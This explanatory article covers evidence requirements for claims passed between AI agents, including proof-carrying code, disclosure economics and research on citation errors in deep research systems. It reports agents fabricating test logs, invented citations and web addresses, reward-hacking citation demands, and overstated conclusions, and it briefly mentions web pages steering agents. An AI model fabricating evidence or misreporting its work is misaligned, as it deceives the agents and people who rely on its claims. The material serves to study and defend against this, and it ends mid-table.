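# Requiring evidence, citations or checkable proofs for claims between AI agents

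## What it means to require evidence from another agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. Agents increasingly work in teams, and much of the information each one acts on comes from other agents. A *claim* is a statement that one agent passes to another as true, such as that the tests passed, that a report contains a certain figure, or that a theorem holds. An *evidence requirement* is a rule that a claim is accepted only if it comes with checkable support of a stated kind. The *checker* is the program, model or person that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. An *admission gate* is a step that blocks claims whose evidence the checker does not accept.

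A coding agent that has just fixed a bug might tell a release agent, which decides whether the new version ships, that "the tests passed". Without evidence, the release agent knows little more than that the coding agent sent the message. The coding agent could have sent the same message without running the tests, or after misreading the output. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, a proposed protocol for messages between agents, points out that ordinary channel security does not help, because it establishes who the sender is, and the sender is the party in doubt. Ghosh also gives reasons to trust language models less than conventional software. Any web page or email that an agent reads may steer it, and models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. If one agent accepts a false claim, every agent downstream then uses it as a premise.

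If the coding agent pastes in a log, the release agent can compare its test names, timings and count of passes with the files in the repository. But the coding agent could have made up the log without running the tests. A language model can produce convincing test output about as easily as it produces the original claim, so the log mostly adds details that a careless forger might get wrong.

Suppose a separate service runs the tests and signs a log of the result, and the coding agent can neither edit the log nor reach the signing key. If the release agent trusts that service, it knows that a particular command ran and finished without an error, but not that the code works. Ghosh notes that test programs accept options under which they run no tests and still report success, and that they read settings from files the coding agent may have written. The log may also be *stale evidence*, meaning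 that the code has changed since the tests passed. If the coding agent had signed the log with its own key, the signature would have added even less. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a sender's signature is evidence only of who wrote the message.

Finally, the coding agent could send the exact version of the code, the test command and a description of the environment, so that the release agent can rerun the suite. The release agent then has a fresh result and doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. Rerunning the suite takes computing time and sometimes a good deal of set-up, and the result is still limited as evidence. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a fixed program reruns the inputs that a model submits as proof of a bug. Reproducing a crash establishes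 that it can happen, but a clean run establishes only that it did not happen that time.

### Four kinds of evidence and three questions

Agents can attach four kinds of evidence to a claim. A *source* is a document, usually with a pointer to the relevant passage. An *executable test* is a program that anyone with the code can run to get a pass or fail result. A *formal proof* is a derivation in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. A *retrieval trace* is a log of the searches an agent ran and the pages it received. It provides evidence about what the agent did as well as what it concluded.

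Whatever the kind, the checker has to settle whether the evidence is genuine, whether it supports this claim, and whether it is enough.

| Evidence | Genuine when | Does not support the claim when | Not enough when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | the document exists and contains the passage | the passage is about something else, or is weaker than the claim | better documents contradict it |
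| Executable test | the run took place, on this version of the code | the test exercises some other behaviour | the claim covers many more cases than the test |
| Formal proof | the proof checker accepts every step | the formal statement differs from the claim in words | the proof rests on assumptions that nobody has established |
| Retrieval trace | the log matches what the agent really searched for and received | the pages do not bear on the claim | the agent left out searches that went the other way |

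A program can often decide whether evidence is genuine, but genuine evidence may not support the claim. He et al. grade each entry in an agent's record by the evidence behind it. An entry is "filled" if it holds only the model's prose, "cited" if it points to a line of code that exists, and "witnessed" if the checking program produced the observation itself. They are explicit that "cited" means only that the line exists, and that it may have no bearing on the sentence beside it.

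Deciding whether evidence supports a claim usually takes some reading. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that grades finished agent runs against a list of criteria. It mechanically compares exact values with the stored ones. For anything interpretive, it calls a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage, which is meant to keep the investigating model's earlier reasoning from influencing the judgment. In the paper's worked example, an assistant told its user that a spending report was up to date. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved gave $1,832.48. Finding the mismatch required the run's trace, because the reply and the report alone did not reveal it.

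Results from Sanayei and colleagues suggest that a checker is much less accurate when it relies only on the agent's own account. They scored graders on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 runs of a personal assistant, using F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A grader that read only the agent's final response scored at most 0.70 with any of eight underlying models, while Sauron reached 0.96 with the strongest. The two systems differ in more than their access to evidence, so that access cannot explain the whole gap. In a separate test with planted faults, rival graders still trailed Sauron when given the full trace, which suggests that Sauron's claim-by-claim checking also helps.

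For sufficiency there is an exact definition, from Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*. Let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the true value of the claim for that run, and φ(τ) the evidence that survives from it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim exactly when, for any two possible runs,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence is sufficient for a claim only when no true case and false case could leave the same evidence. The pasted log is insufficient because the agent could have made up the same text that a passing test run would produce. Under this definition, whether a log is sufficient depends on the claim it is meant to support. Zhu and Chang applied the definition to twelve claims about a simulated market, such as the seller's profit on a sale and whether two experimental groups differed only in the treatment. A generic signed receipt was sufficient for none of the claims.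 A receipt that also opened the private details of the transaction was sufficient for six. Their full record was sufficient for all twelve, as one would expect from a format designed around those claims.

Genuine evidence can also mislead when the sender selects what to show. If an agent runs an unreliable test suite five times and sends only the log from the one run that passed, that log is genuine and relevant to the claim, but inspecting it won't reveal the other four runs. Zhu and Chang address this by fixing the list of expected runs before any of them starts. When they withheld one final record from a trial of 30 transactions, their checker could no longer confirm that the set was complete and returned an inconclusive verdict.

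That verdict is an *abstention*. It means "not shown", which is different from both "shown" and "false". Ghosh's protocol also has one. Sauron does not, and marks a criterion as unmet when it lacks verified support. This is simpler, but a reader of the grade cannot tell whether a claim was refuted or only lacked support. The opposite mistake, accepting a claim that is false or unsupported, is a *false accept*.

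### Cheap talk, and why silence can be informative

Economists have studied the same situation since the early 1980s, mostly with a seller and a buyer in place of two agents. They call it *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by making a statement and nobody can verify it. In the founding model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a sender who knows more than the receiver reports only a coarse range that contains the truth. The sender can convey more information when the two parties' interests are more closely aligned. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if they have common interests, but talk conveys nothing if their interests are directly opposed. A coding agent that earns credit for finished tasks and a release agent that is held responsible for broken releases fall between these extremes.

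Under *verifiable disclosure*, the sender may withhold information or be vague, but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the consequence with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and a seller who foresees this discloses everything.

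Milgrom (1981) proves a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. The seller can always disclose everything, so the seller will only choose a report that gives the buyer at least as high an estimate of quality as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If one report led to an estimate higher than the data warrant, another would have to lead to one that was too low, and no seller would choose that report. So every estimate matches the data, and the seller has hidden nothing that matters to the purchase.

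The same argument applies to the two agents. If a coding agent whose tests passed could easily have attached a record that it had no means of forging, then a bare "the tests passed" should lead the release agent to suspect that they did not. The omission is informative because evidence is required. Under cheap talk, silence means little, because a sender with bad news would simply have claimed success.

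The conditions are strict, though, and several of them look doubtful for AI agents:

- The receiver must be able to tell when the sender is holding something back. Milgrom concedes that this amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- The receiver must be able to take it all in. In a variant where the buyer can absorb only *k* pieces of data, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable ones.
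- The receiver must know that the sender has the evidence. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, models managers who may be withholding information or may simply have none, and *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that the argument from silence breaks down under this kind of doubt.
- Disclosure must be cheap relative to what it gains. Some cost is tolerable: *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure fails only when the cost is large enough to offset the benefit for some senders.

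Receivers do not always infer bad news from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran the game with people in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A release agent may have the same weakness. With an admission gate, the agent doesn't need to make the inference, because the gate blocks any claim that lacks evidence.

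### Proof-carrying code

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the seller cannot lie. In software, someone has to build that property, and the clearest early example is proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee wanted an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to run programs from untrusted sources without monitoring every step as they run (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the method more fully.

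The consumer of the code first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer compiles the program, constructs a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both to the consumer. The consumer derives from the code itself the logical formula that must hold for the program to be safe, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the consumer can run the program repeatedly without further safety checks.

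The producer does nearly all the work. Finding a proof may take extensive search or human help, but the producer does it only once. Checking the proof is routine, and Necula reports that a simple version of the core checker takes only a couple of pages of code. The consumer has to trust that checker and the soundness of its own policy, but it doesn't have to trust the producer or use signatures. Tampering doesn't help an attacker, because either the check fails or the altered program still has a valid proof and is therefore safe.

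The consumer derives the formula to be proved, so the producer cannot prove something easier and present it as what was required. A release agent loses that protection if it lets the coding agent choose the test command, so Ghosh requires receivers to compare the command with the ones they accept. A proof of safety also doesn't show that code is correct, since a network filter can respect every memory rule and still select the wrong packets.

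Ghosh names proof-carrying code as the model for PCM, but the "proof" in a PCM message is a signed record made by a party other than the agent. The receiver has to trust whoever keeps the record, which the consumer in Necula's proof-carrying code never had to do. Most evidence that agents exchange requires the same kind of trust, because no derivation can establish that a past event, such as a test run, took place.

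### When forging pays

Some evidence falls between a claim that takes no effort to make and a proof that nobody can fake, because an agent can forge it with some effort and risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of this range. Between them, lying requires effort to falsify evidence and brings penalties when an audit detects it. In the model, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear, and messages approach the truth as the effort and penalties increase.

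A much smaller model, offered purely as an illustration, brings in a choice that agents face constantly: whether to look for evidence at all. An accepted claim pays the agent 1. The claim is true with probability *p*. Looking costs *c*, which is less than *p*, and turns up genuine evidence exactly when the claim is true. Genuine evidence always passes. Forged evidence costs *f* to make and passes with probability *q*, and the agent loses *L* if the checker catches it. A forgery is therefore worth

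F = q − (1 − q)L − f.

The agent's options have these expected payoffs:

| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Looks, and stays silent if it finds nothing | p − c |
| Looks, and forges if it finds nothing | p − c + (1 − p)F |
| Forges without looking | F |

If F is at most 0, forging never helps. The agent looks, because p − c is positive, and stays silent if it finds nothing. If F is above 0, forging after an empty search is better than staying silent. Looking first is still worthwhile as long as p − c + (1 − p)F is greater than F, which simplifies to F < 1 − c/p. Above that value, the agent forges without looking. For a bare assertion, q = 1 and f = 0, so F = 1. This exceeds 1 − c/p whenever c is above 0, so an agent that only needs to assert has no reason to look first.

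With p = 0.6, c = 0.1, f = 0.02 and L = 1, F = 2q − 1.02, and the thresholds are q = 0.51 and about q = 0.93. Below 0.51, every accepted claim is true. Just above it, the agent forges evidence after each empty search, slightly more than half the forgeries pass, and about a quarter of accepted claims are false, so a small decline in the checker can cause a sudden drop in reliability. Above 0.93, only 60% of accepted claims are true, the same share as if the release agent had believed everything. The gate is then worse than no gate, because it also rejects some true claims that the agent could have supported honestly but didn't.

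A heavier penalty can substitute for a more accurate checker. With L = 4, the thresholds rise to about 0.80 and 0.97. The effort of looking, *c*, affects only the upper threshold. If *c* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent stops looking at q = 0.76 instead of 0.93, so a requirement that takes more effort to meet honestly leads to wholesale fabrication at a lower q. Rewarding candour also helps. If an honest report of an empty search earned 0.3 instead of nothing, forging after such a search would be worthwhile only above q = 0.66.

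The model leaves out honest error. It assumes that genuine evidence is available exactly when the claim is true, but a test suite can pass on broken code, and an agent can misunderstand a real passage it cites. No penalty for forging evidence would prevent these false accepts, because the evidence is genuine.

Requiring evidence also excludes true claims for which no evidence is available. PCM recognises four types of claim: that tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a given server, and that it wrote a given file. "This design will be easier to maintain" fits none of these types but may well be true. A strict gate blocks such claims along with false ones, and the more true claims it blocks, the less a receiver can infer from the absence of a claim.

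Agents may not maximise a payoff. A language model can produce a false test report without any calculation, simply because such reports are common at that point in a conversation, or because a web page contained instructions to do so. It can also decline to forge a report when forging would bring a higher payoff. Payoffs are still relevant to how an agent's behaviour develops. Sanayei and colleagues note that developers use graders' verdicts as rewards in training, and that a grader that accepts an agent's claim of success without checking it may reward convincing false reports.

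## Citations passed between agents in deep research systems

Deep research systems already work under a loose evidence requirement. A user asks a question, a team of agents searches the web, and the system returns a long report whose factual sentences should cite pages the reader can open. The agents pass each other notes with citations, and the agent that writes the report works mainly from those notes. Agents rewrite this material several times before it reaches the user, and each time they have to preserve both the citation and the fact it supports.

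In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citations through three open-source systems to find where the citations go wrong. In May 2026, two of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, ranked first and second among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks.

In AI-Q, an *orchestrator* divides the question among *subagents* and assembles the report from what they send back. A planner subagent drafts an outline, and researcher subagents send queries to a commercial search service. For each query, the service returns text from the top three pages and a short answer summarising all three. Hirsch and colleagues treat this service as an agent too, the *searcher*, because it condenses documents as the others do. A researcher reads the results and writes a note of about a page with numbered citations. The orchestrator receives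 the note with snippets from the cited pages appended. It can also call up a register of the title and address of every page the team verified during the run.

MS-Agent puts an extra layer of notes between the sources and the report. Its searcher condenses pages one at a time, and its researchers store their findings as evidence notes, each with an identifier and a list of source addresses. A reporter then drafts the report chapter by chapter and cites the notes by identifier. The orchestrator edits the draft and should replace the identifiers with web addresses. Sometimes it leaves them in, and the user gets citations to internal notes they can't open.

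Both systems use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the agents below it. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on a small open model, Nemotron Nano 30B. The third system, TrajectoryKit, uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role.

### Recall, precision and what they leave out

*Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Suppose a report makes ten statements that need a citation. Six have one supporting citation each, one has a single citation that doesn't support it, and three have none. Recall is 6 out of 10 (60%) and precision is 6 out of 7 (86%). An agent can have high precision and still leave many claims without support.

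*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a citation measure called FACT along with its tasks. A judge model extracts every pair of a statement and a cited URL from a report and merges duplicates. A program downloads each page, and the judge decides whether the page supports the statement. *Citation accuracy*, a form of precision, is the share of pairs that pass. *Effective citations* is the average number of passing pairs per task. In the original tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had an accuracy of 81% with 111 effective citations per task, and OpenAI's Deep Research had 78% with 41. GPT-4o with search had a higher accuracy than either, at 88%, but fewer than five effective citations per task.

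*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to read the full traces of two research systems. GPT-5 found content with no basis in the retrieved evidence in 25 of 100 reports from one system and 80 of 100 from the other. The systems' FACT scores were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.41, possibly because FACT does not penalise a system for uncited claims.

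### Testing a sentence against what its writer had read

Recall for a finished report shows how many statements lack support, but not which agent lost that support. Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent's sentences against that agent's own inputs. The test assumes that the inputs are correct, and the agent is responsible for writing only what they support and carrying their citations forward.

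One of their examples comes from an AI-Q researcher. Its note states that the US arm of the accounting firm PwC will invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and that this is roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The sentence cites PwC's press release. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, takes it through five steps:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the researcher's inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the passages appear there word for word. The press release gives the investment, and a LinkedIn post and another PwC article give the percentage. Together they cover the sentence. Had no input contained the percentage, the verdict would have been *hallucination*.
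2. The judge identifies the source of each passage.
3. The judge sets aside any passage without a source and asks whether the rest still support the sentence. Here they do. Had the percentage come only from an unsourced passage, the verdict would have been *uncited input reliance*.
4. The judge lists the sentence's own citations and finds only the press release. With no citation at all, the verdict would have been *uncited output*.
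5. The judge keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites and checks support once more. The press release does not contain the percentage, so the verdict is *insufficient citations*.

The test establishes where a statement came from, not whether it is true. If $1 billion is 0.5% of annual fee income, that income is $200 billion. If the percentage refers to one year's share of the $1 billion, the income is about $67 billion. The five steps would not reveal which reading, if either, is right.

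The test can also fail a sentence that a reader would accept. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and added details that none of its inputs contained. The cited page discusses some of these details, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model had prior knowledge of these issues. They still count the sentence as a hallucination because the orchestrator had received no evidence for the added details.

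The method traces an error in the final report by first applying the five-step test to the orchestrator's sentence. If the sentence fails, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. If it passes, the method tests the supporting passages written by the previous agent, and continues back this way until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

In one trace, AI-Q's search service summarised several articles about a new US Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. The summary added a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases and share it with civilian users, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the commitment and cited two of the articles. The orchestrator condensed it to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and cited three. The researcher and orchestrator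 both passed because they had reported their inputs faithfully, but the user received an invented claim with citations to three real articles.

### Where the errors start

Hirsch and colleagues ran the test on 20 DeepResearch Bench questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The first six rows below give the share of an agent's sampled outputs that contained an error.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
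| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher: extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher: summaries | 62.0% (several pages at once) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Citation recall of the final report** | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
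| **Final errors that started at the orchestrator** | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents made few errors when they worked from one page and many when they combined several. The agents also ran on different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise one page at a time, yet their error rates are 0.9% and 14.9%, and Hirsch and colleagues attribute the gap to their different models.

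AI-Q's orchestrator erred less than half as often as its researchers, yet 200 of the 236 errors traced in AI-Q's final reports (84.7%) started with the orchestrator. Researchers started 35 and the searcher one. This is partly because a researcher's mistake reaches the report only if the orchestrator uses that sentence, while all the orchestrator's mistakes are already in the report. The tracing rule also leaves out some researcher errors. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, tracing stops at the orchestrator and the invention isn't counted. The orchestrator did something wrong in all 200 cases, but fixing it would still leave some of those sentences unsupported.

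The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were faults in citing material that the orchestrator had. In MS-Agent, the hallucination share was about 11%, so its recall of 28.5% mostly reflects poor record-keeping. Part of that low recall comes from the leftover note identifiers, which Hirsch and colleagues discard because a reader can't use them. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it, so its recall of 7.1% mostly reflects fabrication.

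### Telling the orchestrator to use only cited information

Hirsch and colleagues then tested a citation requirement by adding one sentence to the instructions of AI-Q's orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." In a separate version, they removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator only the raw snippets from the cited pages, since single-page extracts had proved the most reliable material in the system. They ran each version on 50 questions, so the baseline differs from the 58.7% above. The figures after ± are standard errors.

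| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Told to use only cited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| Given snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

Hirsch and colleagues describe the gains in recall as substantial, but the evidence for them is weak. The instruction raised recall by 5.1 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.0 points, so chance could easily produce a gain that large. All versions answered the same 50 questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a firmer result, but the published errors are for each version separately. The best-supported gain is the 6.5-point increase in precision from the snippets, which is about 1.8 standard errors.

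The judge adds further uncertainty. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences, a sample so small that the true rate could be about 12 points higher or lower. The judge was choosing among six labels, which is harder than the yes-or-no decision used to calculate recall. Random mistakes would mostly make a real difference between versions harder to detect, but a bias could create a false difference, for example if the judge were more likely to accept a doubtful sentence with a citation next to it.

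There is better evidence that the instruction changed how the orchestrator behaved. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. By subtraction, the other two kinds, insufficient citations and reliance on uncited input, rose from about 22% to about 47%. Without new errors of these kinds, their share could have doubled only if the orchestrator's total errors had fallen by more than half, and the small rise in recall rules that out. The orchestrator seems to have often met the requirement by attaching a citation that did not cover the sentence.

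Report quality, also scored with DeepResearch Bench, did not change. A program strips out the citations, and a judge model then compares the report with a reference report. The score would register a loss of content or insight, but perhaps not the loss of a few true sentences. Some loss is likely under a strict rule against uncited statements. In *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), web-connected models voted on the uncited factual statements in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research and accepted 95.8% of them as correct. Only 78.9% of the cited statements matched their source. The first figure measures truth and the second measures support, but they suggest that such a rule would mostly remove true statements.

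### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation can be *fabricated*, meaning that the address or document never existed; *unsupportive*, which here means that the page exists and is on the right topic but does not establish the claim; or *irrelevant*, meaning that the page is genuine but about something else. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested for all three in reports that 14 models wrote in answer to research questions. A program checked whether each link opened, then a judge model decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table gives the share of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

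| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Among the 11 commercial models, at most 6% of links failed to open, and between 4% and 19% of citations failed the relevance check. If no irrelevant page passed the factual check, then between 19% and 49% of citations led to a page that was on topic but did not support the sentence. This was the most common fault, and a reader who clicked a few links and saw plausible pages would miss it.

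### Fabricated addresses

A dead web address may be invented, or it may have belonged to a real page that has since gone. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted an address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Across ten systems answering DeepResearch Bench questions, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. Of a further 168,021 addresses from three newer models, 8.2% were dead.

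Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, so real pages it never captured would count as hallucinated and push the estimate up.

The two deep research agents in the study hallucinated 10.7% of web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models using simpler search. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for nearly all of that gap. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, and most of its dead links were stale rather than hallucinated. Rao and colleagues speculate that OpenAI's agent may be limited to addresses it has visited, but they could not inspect its design.

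Asking a model for citations can increase fabrication when it has no sources to draw on. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models, some of them base models and some further trained as assistants. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the further-trained models by 47.8 points relative to the base models. Part of that increase came from the demand for a longer answer. Compared with a prompt that asked only for length, the request for citations added 28.4 points, or 12.6 in the preregistered analysis. A simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they cited more. AI-Q's orchestrator received a similar request for citations, but it had real pages to cite.

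Dead links are comparatively easy to remove. Rao and colleagues built a tool, urlhealth, that reports whether an address is live, stale or probably invented, and let three models call it while they answered 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This took an average of between 1.6 and 4.1 rounds of correction per question. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocking, but 89% of a sample of these checked in a real browser were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

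Agents can meet a requirement for reachable citations without supporting more of their claims. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) added a repair step to a team of agents that answers legal questions, and tested it on 100 bar exam questions. The step looks for a working page to replace each unreachable citation, and drops the citation if it can't find one. Unreachable citations fell from 2.4% to 0.9% of claims, partly because the agents gave fewer citations. Claims with no citation rose from 13.2% to 36.6%, which Yuan and Wang attribute to the repair step. The share of claims with a supporting source hardly changed, going from 23.7% to 23.4%.

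### Real pages that don't support the claim

Estimates of how many citations fail to support their claims vary greatly with the strictness of the check. In the strict check used by Onweller and colleagues, a judge fails a citation if the facts are absent from the page or uncertain. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the writer may not have meant it to cover. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports lower rates for biomedical questions. Two judge models checked claims against the title and abstract of each cited paper, counting partial support as a pass, and found no support in 15.9% and 10.6% of citations.

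Some cited pages contradict the claim they are meant to support. *MagTrace* (2026) tested agents that look up the magnetic properties of materials. Among citations whose abstract the judge could read, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time when a model answered from memory, 5% with a single search, and 7% with a full search agent. All of these papers exist, so checking only that a cited paper exists would not catch these errors.

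In tests by Onweller and colleagues, two models cited sources less accurately when allowed more tool calls for searching. With 2 calls, about 80% of each model's citations passed the factual check. With 150 calls, 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations and 17% of GPT-5.4's passed, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many pages, which would fit the high error rates of AI-Q's researcher agents.

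A conclusion can also overstate its sources even when no single citation is plainly wrong. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use the term *smoothing* for cases where an agent finds mixed or narrow evidence but reports a firm, general result. They scored the main conclusions of reports from seven systems on a scale from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. In every set of questions, at least a fifth of each system's claims scored 3 or more. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was between 85% and 93%.

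Irrelevant pages are less common on average, but some systems cite them often. *BizSage* (2026) describes an audit of twenty literature surveys from each of three research systems. One system, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references and would have looked nearly perfect if judged on fabrication alone, but about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields.

### Comparing citations with the retrieval trace

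To catch fabricated web addresses, Hirsch and colleagues compared each report's citations with the run's log and discarded any whose address the system had not retrieved. A program can do this by matching text, without a judge model or a visit to the web. A retrieved page still passes if it has since vanished or blocks automated visitors, so this check doesn't need the archive that Rao and colleagues used to tell dead links from invented ones.

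A strict comparison also rejects real addresses that a model recalls from its training, along with invented ones. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that most, but not all, of the addresses that conversational LLM agents cite come from their search results. Rejecting the rest may be reasonable, because an agent that did not retrieve a page during the run has no record to support its claims about that page.

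Checking citations against a log of retrieved addresses doesn't detect whether the pages support the claim. All three articles cited for the Space Force claim were real pages, but none contained the claim. Irrelevant citations can also pass the check, since a badly worded query puts irrelevant pages in the log. Like the "cited" grade that He and colleagues use, a match establishes only that the source exists. A list of approved addresses can even make a poor citation easier to produce. AI-Q's register gives the orchestrator a title and a working address for every page, and Hirsch and colleagues designed their test to detect when the orchestrator cited a page based only on its title.

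A more detailed log that separates pages an agent opened from those that only appeared in its search results helps somewhat. Singha Roy and colleagues found that one system, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Such a log would identify the other 81%. However, a search snippet is sometimes enough to support a claim, and an agent can open a page and still misreport it.

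Further checking requires reading the cited page. If the log stores the text that the agents received, a checker can compare the claim with that text, as Hirsch and colleagues did, even if the page is paywalled or has since been edited. The checker then depends on the log being accurate, which fetching the page again independently would avoid. It also depends on a judge model, with the error rates already described. Detecting smoothing requires reading more than the cited passage, because the evidence against a claim may be in a different document. For each claim, Singha Roy and colleagues had to run two agents over all of a report's cited documents, one looking for support and the other for anything that limited or contradicted the claim.

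## Labelling unsupported claims compared with refusing them

When a check finds that a claim lacks support, a system can label the claim and pass it on, or stop it. The label is usually part of a *provenance record*, which is data attached to a claim that lists its source, its evidence and the agents it passed through. Stopping the claim requires an admission gate. When AI-Q's search service invented a commitment to share tracking data, a record could have shown later agents that no page contained it, while a gate would have kept it out of the researcher's notes.

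The choice matters because many unsupported claims are true, as most of the uncited statements in ReportBench seemed to be. Suppose a receiver gains G by acting on a true claim and loses D by acting on a false one. If the claim is true with probability r, acting is worthwhile when rG > (1 − r)D. If r is 0.958, the ReportBench figure, acting is worthwhile unless D is more than about 23 times G. An agent drafting background notes should probably use such a claim, and an agent about to release software perhaps should not. A gate applies the same threshold to both agents, whereas a label lets each apply its own, if it takes the label into account.

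### A record that travels with the claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested records on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. They chose claims marked "not enough info", which means the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them, and sent them down a line of five agents. Each agent saw only what the previous one had sent and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. No agent received new evidence to verify the claim with.

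Agents in the text-only version passed on plain text, while each agent in the other version received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a structured form. The agents ran on five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model throughout, and a mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite in that order.

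A separate model compared each output with the original claim. "Unsupported detail" is the share of an output's factual statements that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports.

| After five agents | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
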